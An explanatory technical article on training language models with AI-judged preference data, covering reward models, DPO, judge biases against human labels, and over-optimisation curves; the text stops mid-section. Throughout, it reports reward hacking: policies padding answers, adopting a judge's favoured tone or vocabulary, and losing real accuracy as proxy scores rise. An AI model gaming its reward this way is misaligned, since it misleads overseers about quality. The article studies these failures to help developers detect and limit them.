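# Training on AI-generated preference data without over-optimising the judge

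## What is synthetic preference data, and why is an AI judge only a proxy?

Synthetic preference data is a collection of comparisons between language model responses in which another AI model, rather than a person, has judged which response is better. Developers use it for preference training, a late stage in making a chatbot or assistant. By then, the language model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has usually learned from example answers how to respond to requests. Developers then sample several responses to the same prompt, find out which are better, and adjust the model to write more like the better ones.

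Most open-ended requests have no answer key, so someone or something has to judge which response is better. Paid annotators do this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a second language model, the AI judge, does it in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The model being trained is called the policy, and the same model before this stage of training is called the reference model.

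### Where the practice came from

The first large documented use of synthetic preference data came from Anthropic. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting human labels on harmful text. They wrote 16 short principles, showed a language model a prompt with two responses and one randomly drawn principle, and asked in multiple-choice form which response fitted the principle better. This produced 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. Another 135,296 comparisons, about helpfulness, still came from people. Speed was part of the attraction, because developers who change their aims can rewrite a principle and relabel the data instead of hiring annotators again.

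In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained policies on AI labels alone and compared them with policies trained on human labels. They estimated that an AI label cost about 6 US cents at GPT-4's 2023 rates, counting two queries per pair, while a human label from a commercial annotation service cost about 67 cents. The estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and setting up the AI labelling.

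Later estimates put the costs of human and AI preferences further apart. In *Lecture 7* of an online course on this stage of training, Lambert estimates that a human preference costs one to ten dollars or more and an AI preference under one cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default after some early debate about whether it worked, though leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

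### One prompt through the pipeline

In an example from Lee and colleagues' summarisation task, a Reddit user has adopted kittens that turned out to carry a parasite and wants the adoption fee back. One candidate summary mentions a Giardia diagnosis two days after the adoption and the agency's disclaimer about vet bills. The other is a single line stating that the kittens have parasites and the owner wants reimbursement.

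The judge's prompt contains instructions on what makes a good summary, followed by the post, two candidate summaries and a request to explain which is better. After the judge has written its reasons, the researchers add a closing line asking for the preferred summary, "1" or "2". They take the probability the judge assigns to each answer and rescale the two to sum to one. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the list, so the researchers run every pair again in reverse order and average the results. They store the post, the two summaries and the averaged probabilities as a soft label, such as 0.6 to 0.4.

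In the kitten example, the judge chose the longer summary, citing its coverage. When the researchers sampled the judge's reasoning with more randomness, it chose the short summary, giving as its reason a Giardia diagnosis that the short summary doesn't mention. A stored label would not reveal this error.

### How the label trains the policy

The oldest route goes through a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Comparisons don't come with scores attached, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

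$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, and the left-hand side is the probability that the labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

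Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices probable. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other, the loss for one pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. With a soft label of 0.6, training moves the difference between the two scores towards about 0.4. Lee and colleagues note that fitting a reward model to AI labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's labels.

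Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to earn higher scores. The standard objective is expected reward minus beta times KL divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. $D$ is the set of training prompts, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and the policy's own responses, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the same prompts and responses, in units called nats. It is zero when the two models agree, and about 2.3 when the policy's typical responses are ten times as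 likely as under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where the reward model is still accurate and to stop it collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

Several algorithms can do this step. One of them, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average, usually dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. Some older algorithms train a separate network to predict the expected score, which GRPO doesn't need.

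Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that the objective above has a known solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turned round, this expresses the score through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The loss for one pair becomes

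$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Developers can minimise this loss on a stored dataset with ordinary supervised training. There is still a proxy, but it is now part of the policy, and mistakes in the labels affect it just as they would affect a reward model.

Developers can also drop the stored comparisons and use the judge's score as the reward while the policy trains. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate each response from 1 to 10, averaged the possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and rescaled the result to lie between −1 and 1. One reason was that a reward model goes stale. It learns from responses the early policy wrote, and the policy's responses become less like those as training continues. An off-the-shelf judge doesn't depend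 on that sample. This method requires querying the judge for every response, so the researchers used a small judge to save computing power.

For direct scoring, many developers now give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria. In Lambert's example, the prompt requests five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. The hard rules are that the response must list exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and the softer principles are clear organisation and engaging language. A language model often writes the rubric for each prompt too, and gives the criteria weights, including negative ones for common mistakes. Rubrics spread in late 2024 and 2025 as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer.

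### When the score becomes the target

All these methods maximise a proxy reward, a number that stands in for what people want. The standard warning about such numbers is Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The law covers a mild failure and a severe one, which *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates using a simple model. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Picking the highest-scoring responses then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, so quality still rises with the score, but by less than the score does. Noise of this kind can't make quality fall. Gao and colleagues suspect that a fall comes mainly from responses unlike any the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the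 training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

That severe case is over-optimisation, in which further training raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward, the standard an experiment treats as true quality. When the policy exploits a specific flaw in the proxy, researchers also call it reward hacking. Bai and colleagues saw over-optimisation in the first RLAIF work, where over-trained models became too harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts, or ended most such replies with stock reassurance that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

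### Fitting error and judge error

A reward model trained on AI labels stands two steps away from people, and each step adds its own mistakes. Write $r^*(x,y)$ for how good people would find a response on reflection, $j(x,y)$ for the judge's view of it, and $\hat r(x,y)$ for the reward model's score, all on a common scale. Then

$$r^*(x,y) - \hat r(x,y) = \underbrace{\big[r^*(x,y) - j(x,y)\big]}_{\text{judge error}} + \underbrace{\big[j(x,y) - \hat r(x,y)\big]}_{\text{fitting error}}$$

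*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the left-hand side the proxy gap. It describes the target in RLAIF as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values. The two errors can cancel on a given response, but training favours responses that score highly, and an overestimate from either source raises the score.

Cheap AI labels can reduce fitting error, which comes partly from having too little data, but they don't correct the judge's bias. Suppose that people choose the longer of two similar answers 40% of the time, and a judge chooses it 70% of the time. A thousand AI labels will estimate the judge's rate to within a percentage point or two, and a million to within a small fraction of a point. No number of labels from that judge will move the estimate from 70% towards the human rate of 40%. Lambert reports a similar rule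 of thumb, that human preference data has a lot of noise and little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise and a lot of bias.

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for a corrected form of DPO that trains on $N$ AI labels and uses $n$ human labels to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. The bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best one contains a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. Another term shrinks like $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. A third covers errors in adjusting for differences between the human-labelled and AI-labelled responses. Unlimited AI labels would eliminate only the first of these terms. The second falls only if developers collect more human labels or find a judge that disagrees with people less often.

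Using the judge's score directly as the reward removes fitting error, because there is no reward model to fit. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches with the same small model as judge. Human raters preferred summaries from the directly scored policy to those from the reward-model policy 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the reward model, because the judge rated single responses for direct scoring but compared pairs for the reward model. Direct scoring also does nothing to reduce the judge's own errors, which were present in both policies.

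### A stronger model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of the policy's responses at many points in training. Human ratings are expensive, and a reliable curve needs a great many of them because the differences in quality are often small. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality, or gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Finally, the gold model scored the results.

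Experiments of this kind have grown along with the models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Its evaluation drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, over a million in all, which would be too many for most budgets to have rated by humans. This made it possible to measure how much extra labels help. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only about 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase in data.

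These experiments measure fitting error. The gold model both writes the labels and scores the results, so its labels are correct by definition and judge error is zero. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work, because a mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend is a further source of over-optimisation that their setting doesn't capture. They also warn that reward models may resemble one another, in which case a proxy could match a gold model more closely than it would match people's preferences. Aouad and colleagues likewise leave human preferences to future work.

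Adding mistakes to the labels is of limited help in imitating a real judge. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, and found much the same growth. Xia and colleagues imitated a biased judge by flipping 40% of the preference labels at random. But random flips at that rate still leave the better response ahead on average, so enough labels would recover the right order. A real judge's mistakes are systematic, such as favouring longer answers, and a policy can learn to exploit them in a way that it can't exploit random errors.

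An experiment can simulate judge error more realistically by using a weaker model as the judge that supplies the labels and a stronger model as the gold standard. The gap between the two models stands in for the gap between the judge and people. However, if both models overrate the same confident but wrong answer, the gold reward will rise along with the proxy reward, and the result will look like an improvement.

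## How do AI preference labels compare with human ones?

The most direct way to measure an AI judge's error is to give it comparisons that people have already labelled and count how often it agrees with them. People also disagree with one another, so this count is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree. If two careful annotators match on 75% of pairs, a judge can't be expected to match both of them on 95%.

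### Agreement with people

In 2023, Lee and colleagues' best AI judge matched human preference labels on 78% of pairs of Reddit summaries. Earlier researchers had estimated that human annotators agreed with each other 73–77% of the time on that dataset, but their estimate wasn't limited to pairs on which annotators were highly confident, as the 78% was. On dialogue, where Lee and colleagues didn't filter by confidence, their best prompts reached 69% agreement for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

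*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews later studies and concludes that well-prompted judges match or exceed human agreement in subjective domains. Some of the evidence for such claims rests on an uneven comparison that *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns about. Researchers often compare the judge with the majority vote of several people, but compare people with each other one at a time. A majority vote cancels some individual quirks, so it is easier to match than one person's label.

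We can estimate the size of this effect from *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which had 288 online participants compare written arguments. The judge matched the majority 72% of the time, while pairs of participants matched each other only 56% of the time. If each participant independently takes the majority's side with probability $p$, two participants agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is 56% when $p$ is about 67%. On that assumption, the judge's lead over a typical person is about 5 points instead of 16. The paper also reports a fairer test, which left out one participant at a time and compared that person's choices and the judge's with everyone else's. The judge did at least as well as the person 84% of the time.

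In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI models, six annotators each decided whether 30 responses broke a given rule. The AI judge agreed with individual annotators in 86.7% of 180 comparisons, and annotators agreed with each other in 88.9% of 90. However, spotting a broken rule is a narrower task than choosing the better of two answers.

In the largest recent test on open-ended chat, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (*Reliability without Validity*, 2026) ran 21 judges on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with expert human labels. The judges agreed with the experts on 79–85% of the pairs that the experts didn't call a tie. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored 83%, and the best models of early 2026 scored 85%. Strong judges had already passed 80% on general chat in 2023, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). This slow progress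 suggests that much of the remaining disagreement comes from the human labels.

Norman and colleagues argue that raw agreement flatters judges, because two labellers who guess will sometimes match. They prefer Cohen's kappa, which is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each of them uses each label. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. On MT-Bench it ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, which looks much worse than 79–85%. Chance can't explain the whole gap. If labellers matched by accident a third of the time, as Norman and colleagues assume, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out and kappa seems to include. If so, judges are much better at picking the winner of a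 pair than at recognising when there isn't one.

### Trials in which people rated the trained models

Preference labels matter because of the models trained on them. Lee and colleagues trained small PaLM 2 models (a 2023 Google model family) on three tasks, using the same comparisons with either human labels or labels from a much larger PaLM 2 judge. Human raters then assessed about 6,000 responses, with three people rating each. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the table below shows how often they preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's. For harmless dialogue, it shows the share of replies they rated harmless, which was 64% for the starting model.

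| Task | AI labels | Human labels | AI labels, corrected for length | Human labels, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | 71% | 73% | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue | 88% | 76% | 91% | 78% |

Raters chose the model trained on AI labels over the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, and neither rate differs significantly from a tie. The AI-label model's advantage in harmlessness was significant. The researchers noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as an author's age, while the one trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. A blind ranking of 70 examples showed no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence.

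Reward models trained on AI labels predicted held-out human labels less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, by 5 points for summaries, 8 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness. Yet people liked the resulting policies as much or more. This may be partly because the held-out labels came from the same source as the human training labels, so a reward model trained on human labels could gain accuracy by learning that source's quirks. Agreement with stored human labels is therefore an imperfect guide to how useful a judge will be in training.

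This trial is now three years old, and its judge was far larger than the policy. Lambert notes that no study has worked out the right balance of human and AI preferences across all domains, partly because academic researchers struggle to get high-quality human data.

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) challenged AI labels in a different way in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, by asking whether a strong model is more useful as a judge or as a source of example answers. In the usual pipeline of the time, developers first trained a model to imitate answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. The second step typically raised the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points on 805 test instructions. But training the model to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no preference step, worked as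 well or better. When GPT-4 supplied both the example answers and the preferences, the preference step added little or nothing.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile of quality and the student's around the 40th. Preferences between the student's own answers can only teach it to favour the best of a weak set, while imitation can bring it to the teacher's level. The study is evidence that some early gains from AI feedback came from using a better model in the second step. It doesn't show how AI labels compare with human ones, because it had no human-labelled arm and no human raters.

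### Biases in AI judges

Researchers test an AI judge for position bias by showing it the same two answers in both orders and checking whether it picks the same answer or the same position each time. In Lee and colleagues' 2023 experiment, the largest judge picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so for 56%. The largest judge usually favoured the first answer, while the two smaller ones usually favoured the second.

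Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair in both orders and measured how far its rate of choosing one slot departed from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was off by 19, choosing one slot 69% of the time. Newer models weren't always better; GPT-5.4 was off by 8 points. Harder questions also made verdicts less stable. Swapping the order changed the median judge's choice on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark.

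One way to test whether a judge favours longer answers is to correlate the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They describe this as an order of magnitude smaller than the effects researchers reported around 2023, but caution that they used a single judging prompt and switched off the models' extended reasoning. Their test also doesn't hold quality fixed, so it can't measure how a judge would treat two answers that differ only in padding. *STATe-of-Thoughts* still corrects for length as a precaution. A judge that treats ordinary answers fairly may also do worse on answers that training has made longer.

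**Formatting.** Norman and colleagues' audit didn't include the equivalent test for formatting, which presents the same content as plain prose and as headings and bullet points. In *Preference Data*, Lambert lists formatting habits among the biases that pass from preference labels into trained models, but considers them easier to detect and reduce than subtler ones such as flattery.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* reports from earlier work that judges can recognise text they wrote and tend to favour it. A strong model's answers may be better, so a fair test compares the judge's preference for its own answers with human preferences on the same pairs. Later research linked the bias to how familiar the text is to the judge, as well as to whether the judge's own model family wrote it.

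If familiarity drives the bias, a judge may also favour a policy that learned from its outputs or descends from the same base model, which researchers call preference leakage. This could have affected Sharma and colleagues' experiment, because GPT-4 and Claude each judged models that had learned to imitate it. Imitation could therefore have seemed more successful than it was, and measuring the difference would require human raters or an unrelated judge. Lee and colleagues also used a judge and policy from one family, but people did the final rating, so leakage could affect the results much less.

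### Why random mistakes average out and consistent ones don't

Two sets of labels can agree with people equally often but have very different effects on training. For example, in a set of 10,000 comparisons, people might prefer the longer answer 7,500 times, because it contains more, and the shorter answer 2,500 times. One labeller makes the same choices as people, except that a random 25% of its labels are flipped. Another always picks the longer answer. Both agree with people 75% of the time.

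| Labeller | Correct when the longer answer is better | Correct when the shorter answer is better | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 25% at random | 5,625 of 7,500 | 1,875 of 2,500 | 75% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 7,500 of 7,500 | 0 of 2,500 | 75% |

Chance would typically move the figure of 1,875 by only about 22 either way. The right answer keeps a clear majority in both columns, so a reward model trained on many similar pairs can learn when a short answer is better. The flips limit the score gap it learns between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer to about 1.1 points, but it still ranks them correctly. Collecting more labels from the length-biased labeller wouldn't help, because it would still be wrong whenever the shorter answer is better, and a policy trained on its labels would learn to pad its answers.

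Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that DPO and related methods can tolerate many randomly flipped labels. They assume that the examples form two clusters, one for each correct label. If the clusters are well separated, the trained model makes almost no errors on new comparisons until the flip rate comes close to one half. The flip rate must stay below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly like $\sqrt{\log N / N}$ as the number of labels $N$ grows. When the clusters overlap, training needs far more labels to reach the same accuracy.

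Position bias is consistent, but developers can make it close to random error by shuffling the order of the answers, so that position is unrelated to content. Shuffling doesn't reduce bias from length or formatting, because these are properties of the response itself, which the policy can change.

### Are human labels noisier but less biased?

Lambert's rule of thumb, from early debates about RLAIF, is that human labels are noisy and AI labels are biased. The claim about noise is partly right. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in a popular human preference dataset from Anthropic are noisy. AI judges usually give the same label when they repeat a comparison. Norman and colleagues ran 16 of their judges several times on the same comparisons, with the sampling temperature set to zero, and found an average reliability of 0.94 out of 1 on MT-Bench.

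That consistency depends on the judge's randomness setting and on how the question is asked. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict over 95% of the time at zero randomness, but as little as 70% at a higher setting. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared separate ratings of two responses with a direct ranking of the same pair. For both people and AI, the ratings and the ranking disagreed in 60% of comparisons. Repeatability is not evidence of good judgement, since Qwen 3 8B had both the highest reliability of the 16 judges, at 0.99, and the worst position bias.

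The claim that human labels have little bias is weaker. According to *Preference Data*, annotators tend to favour long answers, answers that flatter the user and answers with a strong opening. Lee and colleagues' trial gives a rough idea of the effect of length. The summaries from the model trained on AI labels averaged 164 characters, against 132 for the starting model's, and correcting for length cut the raters' preference for them from 71% to 59%. Some of those 12 points may reflect useful extra content, but length clearly influenced the raters.

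A human dataset usually mixes the individual biases of many annotators, which partly cancel, while a single AI judge repeats its own biases in every label. Biases that most people share don't cancel in either case. The section on data collection covers how far a small number of human labels can correct a judge.

### Where AI labels are good enough

For ordinary summaries and chat, AI labels have produced models that people like about as much as those trained on human labels. AI labels also work well for checking clear rules. When one answer is objectively correct, the choice of judge matters much more. JudgeBench contains 350 such items, in areas including mathematics and coding, and random guessing would score about 50%. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored about 96%, while GPT-4o scored 67% and Qwen 3 8B 65%. All four were within 4 points of each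 other on MT-Bench, which measures agreement with human preferences, so a judge that does well on that measure may still be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Even strong judges do badly on some unfamiliar kinds of preference. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about advertising in chatbot responses, where people could choose either response or a tie. The best of eight off-the-shelf judges scored only 48–50% against the human labels, while guessing would score about 33% if the three options were equally common. A majority vote of all eight did no better. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored 51–56% after training on human preferences, so the labels contained a pattern that the larger judges' choices did not reflect.

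*Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites earlier work showing that judges of harmful content can fall close to chance on responses from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. These responses differ from the ones developers normally use to check a judge. The responses of a policy that has trained against that judge for a long time can also differ from them.

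## How does real quality change as a model is optimised against a proxy?

As training pushes a policy towards higher proxy reward, real quality usually rises at first and then falls. This can happen even with a judge that does well on the tests in the previous section, because training changes which responses the policy gives.

### An example with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A language model can answer a prompt in three ways:

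| Answer | Probability before training | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature, such as a confident tone. C has far more of this feature than A or B. The proxy looks accurate on the untrained model's answers, where its correlation with true quality is 0.88. When two sampled answers differ, they are A and B 92% of the time, and the proxy ranks those two correctly.

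Under the formula behind DPO, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Gans calculates the first and last rows of the next table, and the rows between follow from the same formula.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | KL divergence (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
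| No training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.20 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.64 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.91 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.30 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.91 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy's largest useful distinction is the 0.14 gap between A and B, so light optimisation mostly moves probability from B to A, which improves quality. Once B has almost disappeared, the policy can raise the proxy reward only by replacing A with C. Each replacement gains 0.02 in proxy reward and loses 0.5 in quality. Quality peaks at about 0.862 when $\beta$ is near 0.034, and when $\beta$ is below about 0.008 the policy is worse than the untrained model.

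The formula also gives a general rule for when quality rises and when it falls. If $t = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimisation and $q$ is true quality, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[q] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_t}(q, r)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between quality and proxy reward among the answers the policy currently gives. Quality rises as long as this covariance is positive. In the example, the correlation between the two starts at 0.88, falls to zero when quality peaks, and is almost exactly −1 by $\beta = 0.01$, when the policy answers only A or C. Checking a judge on the reference model's answers measures only the starting correlation.

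The size of the proxy's errors therefore matters less than which answers they affect. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that overrating every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the proxy still ranks the answers correctly.

Average quality also rises and then falls under best-of-n sampling. Answer C has the highest proxy reward, so it wins whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.98^n$. Average quality peaks at 0.844 with four samples and drops below its starting level at nineteen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a response whose proxy reward is far too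 high.

### Measured curves

Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in 2022 with their gold model. They expressed the gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. For reinforcement learning, they estimated the divergence during training.

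Two formulas fitted the results well. Each has two coefficients, whose values differ between the two methods. They are written here as $a$ and $b$ to avoid confusion with the KL penalty. The gold reward is set to zero at the start, so it measures improvement. It peaks where the derivative of each formula is zero, which is when $a - 2bd = 0$ for best-of-n and $a - b\log d - b = 0$ for reinforcement learning.

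| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | $d(a - bd)$ | $d(a - b\log d)$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $a/2b$ | $e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $a^2/4b$ | $b\,e^{a/b - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $a/b$ | $e^{a/b}$ |

For best-of-n, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ controls how quickly the improvement runs out. According to the last row, best-of-n has lost its whole gain when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak, and reinforcement learning when it reaches about 7.4 times. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite there.

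Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, $a$ could stay the same for reward models of every size, while $b$ fell as they grew, so gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

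More data helped only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold reward, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

The formulas also predict the effect of repeatedly collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model as the policy moves. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, the final gold reward is $b\,d\log k$ higher than if one round covered the whole distance. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

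All these curves are averages over many prompts, and the results for a single prompt can be much less smooth. One of the paper's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the answer with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge". With 100, it was an answer about tornadoes, which had a negative gold reward. With 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, and the gold reward was positive again.

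### How general is the pattern?

The same rise and fall appears when the gold standard is an answer key instead of another model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n to GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, with several reward models. As the number of samples increased, accuracy first rose and then declined.

True quality doesn't always rise to a peak and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible shapes for it under best-of-n and similar methods: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall from the start, and a fall followed by a rise. They state a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any measure of quality, but this holds only if quality itself changes direction at most once as the proxy reward increases. Suppose that only responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward are good, along with the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns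 a good response 40% of the time with one sample, 60% with three, 1% with fifty and almost always with 100,000, so the curve turns twice. A developer who sees quality fall therefore can't be sure whether it will recover, or whether a recovery would last.

Quality can also stay flat while the proxy reward rises. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic search rewrote a model's instructions. One rewrite raised an AI judge's pass rate for explanations from 23% to 80% by imitating the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

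*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model against a proxy that rewarded surface features of legal writing, and accuracy fell early in the run. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of the run, the model had lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples.

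The KL divergence logged at those early steps was below 0.01 nats, but this is probably an average per token (the word fragment a model writes at each step). A divergence that small between whole responses could change accuracy by at most about 8 points, which is less than the observed fall, although chance may also explain part of the fall. A response contains hundreds of tokens, so the total divergence that accompanied the fall would be far larger.

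Even with consistent units, a KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach peak gold reward and to pass it. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

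DPO never searches for responses that a separate reward model overrates. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this makes it safer. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of the KL penalty. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's summaries to those in the dataset.

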